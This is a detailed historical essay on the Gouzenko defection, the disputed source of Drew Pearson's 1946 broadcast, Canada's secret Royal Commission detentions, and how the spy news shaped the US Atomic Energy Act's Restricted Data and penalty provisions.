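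British officials thought that Zarubin would warn the agents, who would then escape. On 2 December MI5 telegraphed Stuart Wood, the commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and urged him to keep to the earlier plan. The next day Wood and several advisers told Prime Minister King that the FBI needed more time. King gave up his protest and let Zarubin leave.

Wood's statement was almost certainly untrue, since the FBI had cleared the arrests only days before. Earlier historians thought the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had asked for the delay. Molinaro found no evidence that Hoover was involved and thinks Wood was acting on the British telegram. King already knew what the British wanted and had decided against it, so Wood had a reason to cite the Americans instead. The timing makes this the better explanation, though nobody has found a record of who told Wood what to say.

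King then did nothing for two months. In a memorandum of 5 December, his legal adviser, E. K. Williams, wrote that the evidence was strong enough to convict only four suspects: Lunan, Smith, Woikin and Gerson. Williams proposed a royal commission, in a passage quoted by Clément (2000) in *The Royal Commission on Espionage and the Spy Trials of 1946-9*. A commission could ignore the ordinary rules of evidence and deny suspects lawyers, and it might get the confessions needed for a trial. Canadian officials had been discussing such a commission since October.

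King may have meant to let the case drop, but his diary for 10 November to 31 December 1945 is missing. According to rdnewsnow, Canada's security service later considered whether Soviet agents had stolen the volume, a servant had taken it to sell, or King had destroyed it himself. Without the diary, historians have to infer his intentions during those weeks from his actions and from what British officials wrote about him.

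### Pearson's broadcast and the arrests

On Sunday 3 February 1946 the American columnist Drew Pearson said on his weekly NBC radio programme that a Soviet agent had surrendered in Canada and confessed to "a gigantic Russian espionage network inside the United States". Pearson's emphasis on the United States was misleading, because Gouzenko's papers mainly concerned Canada. Clément dates the broadcast to 4 February, but Pearson's programme aired on Sundays.

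On 5 February King first told his full cabinet about Gouzenko, and the government appointed the Royal Commission, with Robert Taschereau and Roy Kellock as its judges. King denied that Pearson's broadcast had influenced the timing. He said he had waited so that the Americans could follow up their leads, but they had told him to go ahead in November. Canadian officials exchanged telegrams on 24 January about a new clearance to make arrests, so some of them were getting ready before the broadcast. But King acted within two days of the broadcast after two months of doing nothing, and it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence.

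The judges began to hear Gouzenko on 13 February. Pearson had mentioned the case again on the 10th, and they decided to detain the suspects before his next programme. Gordon Lunan was working in London, so officials called him home with a false story about a promotion. On the morning of 15 February the RCMP raided the suspects' homes. The police had planned to start at three o'clock, but King made them wait until six. One squad went to the wrong flat. The police detained eleven people that day and two more the next.

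In a statement of about 250 words on 15 February, King said that secret information had reached a foreign power and that the police were holding several people, but he did not name the Soviet Union or Gouzenko. The same day, Pearson named the Soviet Union and linked the case to the bomb in *Russia is named principal in atomic bomb intrigue*. On 17 February Pearson claimed on the radio that the defector had identified at least 1,700 agents in Canada and the United States, though Gouzenko's papers pointed to about 26. Toronto's *Globe and Mail* ran a banner headline saying that "the atom secret" had leaked.

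The Soviet government admitted on 20 February that a member of its embassy had improperly obtained some information, which it called insignificant. Some American journalists were also sceptical. In March the *New York Times* pointed out that a military attaché could have got much of what Moscow wanted just by asking. But most Americans had first heard of the case from Pearson, who had told them about a huge spy network in their own country and a plot to steal the bomb.

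### Who told Pearson

Pearson knew about the case by 10 January, more than three weeks before he broadcast the story. On that day either Stephenson or Peter Dwyer, the MI6 representative in Washington, reported to London that a British contact had met Pearson without telling the Americans. The contact believed that Pearson knew about Gouzenko and guessed that Hoover had told him.

Whitaker and Marcuse's *Cold War Canada* and Knight's *How the Cold War Began* also attribute the leak to Hoover. He had a motive, since Washington was debating a new central intelligence agency, which he opposed, and a spy scare would strengthen the FBI and the congressional hunt for Communists. He and Pearson often corresponded, and an FBI memorandum records that they spoke by telephone on the day of the broadcast. The call suggests that Hoover was the source, but Pearson already had the story by then and might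 have called him only to check it.

Molinaro argues from two documents that the British probably arranged the leak. The first is an MI5 memorandum of October 1945, probably by Roger Hollis, who had interviewed Gouzenko. It listed ways to handle the case, including an "inspired but unofficial leakage to the press", which would lead to a Soviet protest, an inquiry and then prosecutions. In the second, dated 7 December, MacDonald wrote that nothing seemed likely to change King's mind except perhaps a press leak or more alarming news of Soviet spying. American newspapers were then printing leaked stories about Soviet attempts to learn about jet engines, and MacDonald had something similar in mind for Canada.

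These documents prove that British officials had considered a leak and would have welcomed one, but not that anyone British gave Pearson the story. Molinaro says events followed the October memorandum exactly, but in the memorandum the inquiry comes after a Soviet protest, and King appointed his Commission without waiting for one. Molinaro accepts that nobody knows which person talked to Pearson, though in his conclusion he treats British responsibility as settled.

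Stephenson later claimed in his biography that he and Hoover were responsible for the leak. He had wanted the story to focus on Soviet interest in the United States, as Pearson's broadcast did, and publicity might have saved his New York office from closing. But his claim is weak evidence, because he was known for embellishing his exploits and got on badly with Hoover.

Wellerstein instead says that General Groves leaked the news about Gouzenko to the press in February, but he gives no source and does not mention Pearson. Groves had a strong motive, since a spy scandal would damage the scientists who were campaigning against secrecy. His letter to Senator Hickenlooper also shows that he was passing on details of the case by March. But Wellerstein may have later stories in mind. Whoever told Pearson did so by 10 January, when very few people knew about the case. After 15 February, the story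 was on the front pages, and anyone in Washington who knew the file could add details. Groves could have done that without having had any part in Pearson's broadcast.

Hoover is the most likely source of the original leak. A confidential British report to London named him, and its author had no obvious reason to mislead his own headquarters, unless the author was Stephenson hiding his own role. Pearson's newspaper story of 15 February also fits an FBI source, because its headline alleged a conflict between the State Department and the Justice Department, which included the FBI. The evidence against Hoover is still circumstantial, and he could have talked to Pearson with British encouragement.

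### The secret hearings and the reports

The police took the thirteen suspects to the RCMP's Rockcliffe barracks in Ottawa and held them without charge. At first the suspects could not see lawyers or their families. The guards had nailed the windows shut and kept the lights on day and night, which the RCMP said was necessary to prevent suicides. Police officers questioned the suspects first and sometimes told them they could face execution. Then the judges questioned them in secret at the Department of Justice.

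The judges told the suspects that the law obliged them to answer and threatened those who refused with six months in prison for contempt. They did not mention that the Canada Evidence Act let a witness ask that his answers not be used against him in court. A lawyer would have told the suspects to claim this protection. Lunan, Mazerall and Woikin soon confessed. David Shugar, a sonar specialist, went on hunger strike.

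The Commission named its detainees in three interim reports. After each one, the police released the people in it and immediately arrested them again on criminal charges:

| Interim report | Detainees named | Convictions that stood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1946 | Lunan, Mazerall, Kathleen Willsher, Woikin | All four |
| 15 March 1946 | Boyer, Gerson, Matt Nightingale, Shugar | Boyer and Gerson |
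| 29 March 1946 | Adams, Scott Benning, Halperin, Poland, Smith | Smith |

The public learned about Gouzenko's defection from the first Canadian report, released on 4 March. Clément dates the report to 2 March, when the Canadians sent London a draft. British police arrested Nunn May on 4 March, having waited so as not to disrupt the report. The last five detainees spent about six weeks in the barracks, though Clément gives a maximum of five.

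The final report, dated 27 June 1946, was 733 pages long and blamed the spying largely on misguided sympathy for Communism. It became a bestseller in Canada. The British government's publisher sold it in Britain, and Attlee told Parliament that British missions abroad had received copies for their libraries (Hansard, 1948).

### Counting the arrests and convictions

Accounts usually give totals of 21 arrests and 11 convictions. The 21 were the thirteen people from the barracks, Nunn May in London, and seven others: Rose, Carr, Agatha Chapman, Freda Linton, Henry Harris, William Pappin and John Soboloff. The police accused the last three of helping a Soviet agent obtain a Canadian passport. Some accounts give 22 arrests, but this list has only 21 people.

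Eleven people had convictions that stood: seven of the thirteen detainees, plus Nunn May, Rose, Carr and Soboloff. Courts also convicted Benning and Harris, but both won their appeals, so a count of verdicts before appeal gives 13. Not all 11 convictions were for spying. Carr went to prison over the passport, and Soboloff paid a $500 fine. The count took years to complete because Carr hid in New York until 1949.

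### The argument over civil liberties

Canadian lawyers attacked the Commission's methods during the trials. M. H. Fyfe wrote in the *Canadian Bar Review* that the judges had done the work of a magistrate and a grand jury, which Parliament had never intended. Senator Arthur Roebuck, a member of the governing Liberal Party, said the two judges would have denounced the same conduct if it had come before them in court. Clément's *Spies, Lies, and a Commission* opens with the objection that the RCMP had already done the police work and that no Canadian precedent existed for a royal commission sitting in secret. Legal scholars have not settled the question. *The 1946 Canadian Royal Commission on Espionage (Gouzenko)* (2026) compares the inquiry with a similar Australian one in 1954 and asks whether the judges were independent or complicit.

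The order behind the detentions, P.C. 6444, also drew an objection. In December 1945 Parliament had passed a law extending some wartime powers into peacetime. The order was still secret then, so members did not know they were prolonging a power to imprison people without charge.

The government could argue that it had acted within the law. It had justified the order on the grounds that foreign agents were making a concerted effort to get secrets from public officials, and that disclosure could harm Canada and its allies. The Commission told the detainees that it was only holding an inquiry and had not accused them of a crime. The government could also use the practical argument British officials had made in October, that suspects with time to prepare would agree on their stories and destroy papers. Carr had already left the country. In a Gallup poll in May, 61 per cent of the Canadians who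 had heard of the affair approved of the government's handling of it.

King himself was not fully convinced by this defence. In late February he complained to his adviser Norman Robertson that the proceedings were "far too much like Russia itself". On 1 April he announced that the government had revoked the order.

The practical argument justifies detaining everyone at once and keeping them apart for a few days, but not refusing them lawyers for weeks. The refusal affected the verdicts, because the judge in Mazerall's trial let prosecutors use the Commission's transcripts and ruled that Mazerall should have known to claim protection. Adams, Benning, Halperin, Poland and Smith had refused to cooperate with the Commission, and only Smith's conviction stood. The government probably could not have convicted some of the others without the answers they gave in secret.

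A magistrate freed Shugar at a preliminary hearing because there was too little evidence. According to an MI5 file at The National Archives in London, the Commission's final report nevertheless named him again, and the Department of Health and Welfare dismissed him.

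## What Congress did with the spy news, February to August 1946

When Mackenzie King announced the detentions in Ottawa on 15 February, the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy had been hearing witnesses on McMahon's bill since January.

### The committee before the news

President Truman supported McMahon's bill, S. 1717. McMahon had asked for his views, and Truman replied in a letter of 1 February (Truman Library, 1946). He called the subject one of "paramount importance and urgency," praised the hearings as thorough and impartial, and wanted every member of the new commission to be a civilian. The White House released the letter on Saturday 2 February, and Drew Pearson broke the Canadian story on the radio the next day. Truman had backed the more open of the two bills even though he had known about the spy network for at least four months.

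McMahon had less support among the senators he chaired. They included Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the Army's bill, and two influential Republicans, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Time's *The Congress*, which looks back on five months of the committee's arguments, reports that the senators agreed on one point, that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb. Scientists kept telling them that there was no secret to keep. The senators mostly argued about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The account covers the period after the spy news as well, so Time may have attributed to the winter some agreement that came later. But if senators did think of the bomb as a single secret, they were likely to treat any theft as the loss of the whole secret.

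### The closed session and Groves's testimony

Within days of the raids in Ottawa, unnamed Army sources were telling American reporters that top-secret information was "constantly slipping out" and that no adequate law protected it. *Canada espionage case* (1946), a press report from that week, includes these warnings and a denial from Ottawa that the leaks had involved atomic information. The Army sources exaggerated the gap in the law. The Espionage Act of 1917 already made it a crime to give defence secrets to a foreign power, and the Army still controlled the atomic plants. But the Senate was then writing a new law on atomic information, and the warnings were an argument for making it strict.

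McMahon called a closed session of the committee to hear J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI, Secretary of State James Byrnes and General Groves. Hoover and Byrnes had known about the case since the autumn, but apparently nobody had told the senators.

Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told the senators that Nunn May had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. This confirmed to them that Pearson was right about atomic information, regardless of what Ottawa said. Groves followed up on 12 March with his letter to Hickenlooper about Nunn May's visits to Chicago.

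The news was especially awkward for the scientists lobbying for McMahon's bill, S. 1717, because Nunn May was also a physicist and had visited the Chicago laboratory, one of the two centres of the campaign against the May–Johnson bill. But it could just as easily have embarrassed Groves, because Nunn May had spied while the Army ran the project, and Groves had approved his visits. S. 1717 was not yet law, so it could not have let any secrets out.

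Groves also testified in public late in February. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, his objections to the bill included its weak security, the small role it gave the military, and its leaving finished atomic weapons in civilian hands. He lost on the last point, because the final Act gave the weapons to the Commission, which would deliver them to the armed forces when the President ordered. His complaint about security was much more successful, and it needed little explanation while the Canadian arrests were in the news.

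In private, according to Wellerstein, Groves was not much concerned about the ring, which was only Canadian, but found it useful against the campaign to reduce secrecy. His lack of concern makes sense for the ring as a whole, but not for Nunn May, whose research in Chicago Groves himself called highly secret and important. Groves probably believed that the Russians had learned little about the bomb itself, but he used the case anyway.

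### The Vandenberg amendment

In the same week as Groves's letter to Hickenlooper, the committee approved Vandenberg's amendment to create a military board. The board could examine any matter it considered related to "the common defense and security", and could appeal to the President if it disagreed with a decision by the Commission. Only McMahon voted against the amendment.

Critics objected mainly to the phrase "common defense and security". Almost anything to do with uranium could affect the country's defence, including research reactors and exports of radioactive materials to foreign hospitals. The board would also decide for itself what fell within its powers. A civilian commission might therefore have had to clear most of its work with military officers.

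Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, protested the amendment and warned of military fascism. The scientists' federation and its allies among civic groups urged people to write to Washington, and tens of thousands of letters arrived only weeks after the Canadian arrests. Most opposed the amendment. People who write to a Senate committee are not a fair sample of the public, but the letters show that the spy scare had not silenced the supporters of civilian control.

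Early in April Vandenberg accepted a narrower version, and the board became the Military Liaison Committee. Representative Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat, later explained to the House how it would work, in the debate that the Congressional Record (1946) prints for 17 July:

- The Secretaries of War and the Navy appoint the committee, which can be of any size.
- The Commission must consult it on military applications of atomic energy, including bombs, the control of information about bombs, and the supply of materials for military research.
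- If the committee objects to something the Commission has done, plans to do or has failed to do, it can complain to the two Secretaries.
- Either Secretary can take the dispute to the President, who makes the final decision.

Vandenberg had given up the phrase "common defense and security" but kept the appeal to the President. The liaison committee also kept the right to decide which matters counted as military. Because the Secretary of War could take any quarrel to the White House, the commission would have had good reason to listen to his officers. Andrew May underrated the committee when he told the House that it could only give advice, and that advice it could not enforce "amounts to nothing".

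### The April revision and the Senate vote

The committee changed much of the rest of the bill in April. It kept the five full-time civilian commissioners, with staggered terms so that a President could not normally replace them all at once. The senators added a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses, to oversee the Commission. They also rewrote the section on information, changing its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and adding a category called Restricted Data.

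The Senate committee reprinted the declaration of November 1945, in which Truman, Attlee and King had offered to exchange basic science with any nation, in the appendix to its report on the revised bill. The appendix also included an article on atomic energy by McMahon's adviser, Edward Condon. The committee evidently saw no contradiction between the declaration and the bill's new information section, or wasn't troubled by one.

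Most of the bill's critics had thought it too lax on security. Wellerstein says the April changes satisfied most of them, including the War Department. Scientists still objected in print to the secrecy, but few legislators still agreed with them by the time the bill came to a vote.

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on Saturday 1 June. Time reported that the debate lasted a little over two hours and that senators added two minor amendments. Individual votes were not recorded, so the lack of audible opposition shows only that no opponent thought it worth forcing a count. The next day the Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, wrote to congratulate McMahon on "a proper balance between civilian and military control" and said that professional naval officers agreed with him.

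### The House committee

In the House, the bill went to the Military Affairs Committee, which May still chaired and which had approved the May–Johnson bill the previous November. The committee held hearings from 11 to 26 June, according to the catalogue entry for its *Atomic energy, hearings* (1946). May's report to the House, *Atomic power* (1946), followed on 10 July.

The committee made three changes to the bill to strengthen the military's position. One required the President to appoint one or two representatives of the armed forces to the five-member Commission. Another reserved the post of director of military applications for an officer on active duty. The third let the armed forces make atomic weapons in their own plants if the President approved.

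The heads of the armed services had not asked for military commissioners. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told the committee that his department "did not advocate" them because the liaison committee was enough. W. John Kenney, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, said on 12 June that the bill already covered the Navy's main interests. Price told the House that General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz, the heads of the Army and the Navy, had both approved the Senate's text, and asked who among the members would insist on being more patriotic than they were.

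J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican, countered that Truman had sent the service secretaries and leading officers a directive on 29 January to support the legislation. Thomas had asked the War Department for a copy, and the Under Secretary had told him to go to the President. If Thomas was right, some of the military's support came from following orders.

But Patterson had his own reason for preferring the Senate's bill. He pointed out that the May–Johnson bill had contained no liaison committee or other specific means of keeping the services informed. Forrestal's letter also suggests that he was pleased with the result. John Vorys, an Ohio Republican, said that Patterson mainly wanted a law quickly and had no objection to military commissioners. Durham, who did object to them, agreed with that description of Patterson's position. Most likely the service chiefs would have accepted a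 military member but did not think they needed one.

Not all military officers were satisfied. May said that one of the Navy's principal officers had come to his home the previous Sunday with two amendments, one that would have limited the Act to three years and another that would have rewritten its section on patents. The officer then left for the Bikini atomic tests.

By then May had a reputation for obstructing the bill. He denied it, saying he had proposed three times to send the Senate's text to the House unamended so that members could change it as they liked. Dewey Short, the Missouri Republican who shared control of the debate with him, called the charge "a dirty lie". May also complained that an unnamed senator had told radio listeners the House committee was about to betray them. Thomas's follow-up question makes it fairly clear that May meant McMahon.

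### Spies and secrets in the House debate

Before the debate began on 17 July, Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican on the committee, asked for two extra hours. The majority leader, John McCormack, replied that most members already knew how they would vote. Luce said that they then knew more than the people who had studied the bill for six months, "because we are confused". She got one, for a total of five hours. Short told members that every seat should be occupied. When someone questioned the attendance shortly afterwards, the chairman counted 104 people.

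Harold Knutson, a Minnesota Republican, brought up the Canadian case during May's opening speech. He used it against a civilian commission:

> "The leaks that took place in Canada all came from civilians."

Knutson added that he could not find one officer who had betrayed his trust. He had missed Gordon Lunan, the Canadian army captain who ran a group of agents for the GRU. His argument was weak even without that mistake, because most of the people with access to the secrets the Russians wanted were civilians, so most of the spies would have been civilians whoever was in charge.

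May replied that the bill contained heavy penalties, which he thought went up to a $20,000 fine and five years in prison. Graham Barden, a North Carolina Democrat, said anyone who gave away the secret of the bomb should die for it, and Knutson agreed. May called such an act "treason in its vilest form" and said it ought to carry the death penalty.

Many opponents also argued that the secret was safe as long as the Army kept it. Frederick Smith, an Ohio Republican, asked why anyone should hand it to a new commission. Andrew May was sure that none of the bomb's secrets had leaked, because the press would have found out. Yet Alan Nunn May had pleaded guilty in London eleven weeks earlier to passing on atomic information, and American newspapers had been writing about atomic spies since February. Members could not easily use the Canadian case as a warning about leaks and also claim that the Army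 had let nothing out, but nobody in these exchanges seems to have noticed the contradiction.

Thomas gave the longest speech about spies and secrets, though it was mostly about American scientists. He called S. 1717 possibly "the most dangerous bill" ever introduced in Congress. He said that the Special Committee's counsel James Newman, Edward Condon, and the University of Chicago chemist Harold Urey had helped write it. Newman and Condon had certainly worked closely with McMahon. To show what might happen if Urey became a commissioner, Thomas read aloud a sentence from a letter in which Urey asked for all penalties for security violations to be removed.

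Vorys asked Thomas to read the rest of the letter, which was less alarming. Urey thought the Espionage Act was enough to punish most violations. He had written the letter about the May–Johnson bill in November 1945, before McMahon's bill existed.

Thomas then read a report by Ernie Adamson, counsel to the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which looked for Communist influence. Adamson and the committee's chairman, John Wood, had visited Oak Ridge on 4 June. Adamson reported that scientists' societies there supported world government and international civilian control of atomic materials, and that they admitted writing to people abroad and intended to continue. He also reported that security officers at the site thought the country was "definitely in danger". Adamson wanted the Army to have permanent control of atomic weapons production.

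Adamson did not claim in any of his twelve points that anyone at Oak Ridge had given away a secret. He had found people whose opinions he distrusted, though some of those opinions were close to official policy, since the American government had proposed international control to the United Nations in June. Thomas nevertheless said that if people like these influenced the Commission, he "would not give 10 cents" for America's chance of keeping the secret for another year.

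George Dondero, a Michigan Republican, mentioned another case, in which investigators had found government files in a "Communist office" in New York. He probably meant the 1945 raid on the magazine *Amerasia*, which had nothing to do with atomic energy.

Spies were only one of the reasons for opposing the bill. Forest Harness, an Indiana Republican, spent most of his speech on patents. The bill could force an inventor to license an atomic patent to other companies for a fee, and Harness thought this would stop people from risking money on new inventions. He also feared that the Commission could trade information with foreign countries and that Congress could do nothing about it. The final Act addressed much of that fear by barring exchanges on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that there were safeguards. Short, who said he had never been so "befuddled" in his life, attacked the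 Commission as a vast new bureaucracy and compared the bill to handing an enemy a pistol. But a few minutes later he said that he didn't think there were many secrets about the bomb and that no nation could monopolise science.

Carl Durham, a North Carolina Democrat, responded to Short's remark about secrets by asking if that wasn't why nobody could keep the bomb secret. He promised to vote against the three military changes. He argued that an officer on the Commission would still have to answer to his superiors and so could not exercise independent judgment. He also warned that giving the military more power could damage the talks on international control.

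Helen Gahagan Douglas, the California Democrat who sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, gave the clearest answer to the fear of losing the secret. She rejected the charge that the bill would "give away the secret of the bomb". America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, she said, but the bill could keep the country ahead in scientific research. She was right about the weapons lead, which ended when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about three years after she spoke. But her answer did not deal with people like Nunn May, because a member of Congress could agree that the Russians would eventually build a bomb and still want to stop spies from helping them do it sooner.

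### The amendments, the vote and the conference

The House then made the bill stricter. It required the FBI to investigate everyone who would have access to Restricted Data, and it raised the maximum penalty for the worst disclosures to death or life imprisonment. Barden was still asking for a death penalty when the debate opened on 17 July, so the House must have added it within the next three days. Members also kept the Military Affairs Committee's provision for a military seat on the Commission. The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79.

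A conference committee from the two houses then had to agree on a single text. Time reported that Vandenberg led the senators in refusing to accept a military commissioner and that the House gave way. His defense of civilian control in July was probably less of a reversal than it appears, even though he had alarmed its supporters in March. He had always wanted the military to have influence through a separate body, and the liaison committee already gave it that.

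Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* says that the conference removed most of the substantive House amendments. It did remove the one that had caused the biggest fight, but several of the others became law:

| House amendment | What happened to it in conference |
|---|---|
| At least one military member of the Commission | Removed |
| An officer as director of military applications | Kept |
| Weapons production by the armed forces if the President approves | Kept |
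| FBI investigation of people with access to Restricted Data | Kept |
| Death penalty or life imprisonment for the worst disclosures | Kept, if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it |

Wellerstein is slightly inconsistent about the death penalty. His article correctly says that it stayed in the Act, but in a reply to a reader he lists it among the extreme House proposals and says that the conference removed most of them. Harness did not get what he wanted on patents either, because the Act still allowed compulsory licences for patents important to atomic energy.

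The conference committee finished its report, *Atomic energy act of 1946, conference report*, on 25 July. Both houses accepted the compromise the next day, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

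## How the bill's rules on information became "Restricted Data"

McMahon's bill of December 1945 let scientists publish "basic scientific information" freely and gave the new commission control over the spread of "related technical information". The final Act replaced this division with a single category, Restricted Data.

### The line between science and technique

The bill's definition of basic information, quoted in Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, covered theoretical knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and therapy, and "all results capable of accomplishment", but not the processes or techniques for accomplishing them. A physicist could announce that something worked but might not be free to explain how to do it. Truman, Attlee and King had made much the same distinction in their declaration of November 1945.

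In nuclear physics, however, a scientific result often reveals most of the technical process. In 1940 the Princeton physicist L. A. Turner withheld a paper on making a new fissionable element, plutonium, by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons. McMahon's definition would have let Turner publish the paper as theoretical physics, yet it described in outline what the Hanford reactors later did. The graphite measurements that German scientists got wrong were also just figures from nuclear physics. Also in 1940, Berkeley scientists did publish a very basic discovery, neptunium, the first element heavier than uranium. Their paper contained a clue to plutonium, and some British scientists were so annoyed that their embassy officially protested.

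In January 1946 W. H. Davis told the Senate's Special Committee that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Senator Johnson said the same month that he could not recall one physicist who thought military and peaceful uses were separable. A power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and the scientists had described making plutonium as 75 per cent of the way to a weapon. Groves had testified the previous November that getting the uranium or plutonium was the hardest part of the wartime project, harder than building the bomb. If he was right, the most sensitive information was about the production plants, which industry would also most want to know about.

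All this testimony came before Drew Pearson's broadcast of 3 February, so the senators had a reason to doubt McMahon's line before the public knew of any spies. They could still have settled doubtful cases in favour of publication, as the scientists wanted, but they settled them in favour of secrecy.

### The wording of section 10

McMahon's report on the revised bill, with its rewritten section on information, is dated 19 April 1946. In its final wording, section 10 of U.S. Congress' *An Act for the development and control of atomic energy* defines Restricted Data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from that material. The only exception is data that the Commission decides it can publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

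| | Bill of December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the section | Dissemination of Information | Control of Information |
| Free to publish | Basic scientific information, including results | Anything outside Restricted Data, and anything the Commission releases |
| Under control | Related technical information | All data on atomic weapons, making fissionable material, or using it for power |
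| New crimes | Apparently none | Four, with penalties up to death |

The definition does not mention who produced the data, who owns them or whether anyone has marked them secret. It also does not name bomb design, which Congress added in 1954, although "manufacture" presumably already covered most of it.

Wellerstein writes that McMahon's bill originally had no secrecy provisions, which seems to contradict Quist's description of controls on technical information. Most likely the bill let the Commission decide how much technical information to circulate but did not make leaking it a separate crime. Prosecutors would then have had to use the Espionage Act.

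Much of the open bill survived alongside section 10. The Commission had to distribute, as far as practicable, enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research". When it paid a university or company for research, the contract could not stop the researchers from publishing unless the law already forbade publication. Section 10 itself told the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" on which science depends. According to Wellerstein, McMahon defended the contradiction at the time by saying that the search for a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion. But the Commission could encourage free exchange only where this was consistent with its main duty of controlling Restricted Data for the country's defence.

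### The penalties and the FBI checks

The penalties depended heavily on what the offender intended:

| What the person did | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on or acquired Restricted Data, or removed or destroyed papers and equipment containing it | Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |
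| Passed on or acquired Restricted Data, or removed or destroyed papers and equipment containing it | Intent to give a foreign nation an advantage | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Passed on Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years and $10,000 |

These rules applied to people who held the data lawfully as well as to thieves, whoever received it, and they covered attempts and conspiracies. Section 10 did not punish simple carelessness, so a scientist who talked too freely to an American colleague might have committed no crime under it. Publishing was much riskier legally. Foreigners read scientific journals, and "any foreign nation" included friendly ones, so almost anyone who published a useful paper on reactors had reason to believe that it would help some foreign country. As a check on prosecutors, the Act allowed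 a case to begin only at the express direction of the Attorney General, who first had to advise the Commission.

The House added clauses that required background checks before anyone saw the data. Contractors and licensees had to promise in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the FBI had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had decided that the person was safe. The Commission could not employ anyone without the same investigation, except in an emergency. People whom the Army had already trusted with atomic information could keep their access while the FBI carried out its investigations.

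The checks addressed a weakness in the Nunn May case, in which the Americans had relied on Britain's clearance. A check might have revealed Nunn May's membership of the Communist Party. But the temporary exemption would have protected any spy already inside the American project, at least until the FBI checked him.

### The clauses that came from the November declaration

Section 1 of the Act repeats the November declaration's offer almost word for word, as a programme for sharing information on "the practical industrial application of atomic energy" on a reciprocal basis. But section 10 forbids any such exchange with other nations until safeguards against military use are in place. That main condition also came from the declaration, although the ban looks more like a reaction to foreign spies than any other part of section 10.

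Under the declaration, the governments would presumably have judged for themselves when the safeguards were good enough. The Act instead required Congress to declare by joint resolution that international safeguards "have been established", so the President could not begin exchanges on his own authority even if he was satisfied with a plan. In section 10, the declaration's offer to share basic science with other nations became only a general instruction to encourage free interchange.

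The three leaders signed the declaration eleven weeks before the public heard about the spy ring, so its condition of safeguards and its separate treatment of industrial knowledge cannot have been responses to the headlines. But all three already knew about Gouzenko, which may have influenced the wording. The declaration contained nothing like the new definition of Restricted Data or the crimes attached to it.

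The Act still left open the possibility of international control. Under section 8, a treaty approved by the Senate or a later agreement approved by Congress would override any part of the Act that conflicted with it. If the talks at the United Nations had succeeded, the resulting treaty could have overridden the secrecy rules. The wartime agreements with Britain did not qualify, because Congress had never approved them.

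### Secret by statute

Officials normally make information secret by designating it as such. The Army's atomic security manual of November 1945 followed this practice, at least on paper, and defined classified information as information that someone had officially designated Top Secret, Secret, Confidential or Restricted. "Restricted" was the lowest grade, for relatively unimportant matters. Despite its name, Restricted Data had nothing to do with this grade. Information that met the Act's definition was secret from the moment someone produced it, without anyone having to decide that it should be. Lawyers and officials later called such information "born secret" or "born classified".

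Because Congress had already defined the category, the Commission could release information from it but could not add to it. Wellerstein describes the clause as the last of several awkward attempts to let the Commission enforce secrecy without giving it the power to make things secret. One reason to withhold that power was that a commission could use its own security rules to hide its mistakes, as scientists had warned in 1945. The fixed definition took away some of the Commission's discretion, but it also made almost everything secret to begin with, so the Commission could still hide a mistake by not releasing information about it.

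Wellerstein agrees that this was "monstrously bad reasoning" and thinks the May–Johnson bill would have been less peculiar. Under that bill, the commission would have issued secrecy guidelines much as the Army and Navy did, officials would have stamped their documents, and the Espionage Act would have protected them. The bill was harsher than this suggests, because it also had its own prison terms for breaking security rules, which had alarmed the scientists. But Wellerstein is right about how secrecy would have worked. An official would have had to decide that something was secret, and there would have been no reason to apply his decision to a stranger's private notebook.

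People who had worked on the bomb were used to treating a whole subject as secret from the start. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic information inside the Manhattan Project was "born classified", and that people gave little thought to the principles of classification until they wanted to release some of it. Almost everything known about the subject in America had originated inside the Army's project. In November 1945, when Groves realised that Congress would not pass a law soon, he asked leading project scientists to draw up rules for declassification. The Army's Declassification Organization began full operation in March 1946, a month before the new clause appeared, and the Commission adopted its system that November. Congress therefore kept the wartime arrangement, in which everything was secret and specialists released some of it, and applied it to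 the whole country.

Ordinary classification later moved further from this model. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes a 1978 order by President Jimmy Carter that officials could use to classify private research only if it contained secrets the researcher had already been given or if the government acquired a proprietary interest in the work. Restricted Data had no such exemption, because it rested on a statute, not the President's order.

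The government also had to run a separate system of clearances for Restricted Data. An official needs an atomic clearance to see even a fairly harmless piece of it, whatever other secrets he can already see. Quist quotes two commentators who compared the arrangement to a primitive tribe that dreads someone will steal or copy its image of its war god.

### The gap in the Espionage Act

Quist reports that Congress thought the Espionage Act of 1917 inadequate for atomic information, and that the spy news reinforced this worry. The Act already set severe penalties for giving a foreign government information "relating to the national defense" with intent, or reason to believe, that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum was 20 years in prison in peacetime, and 30 years or death in wartime.

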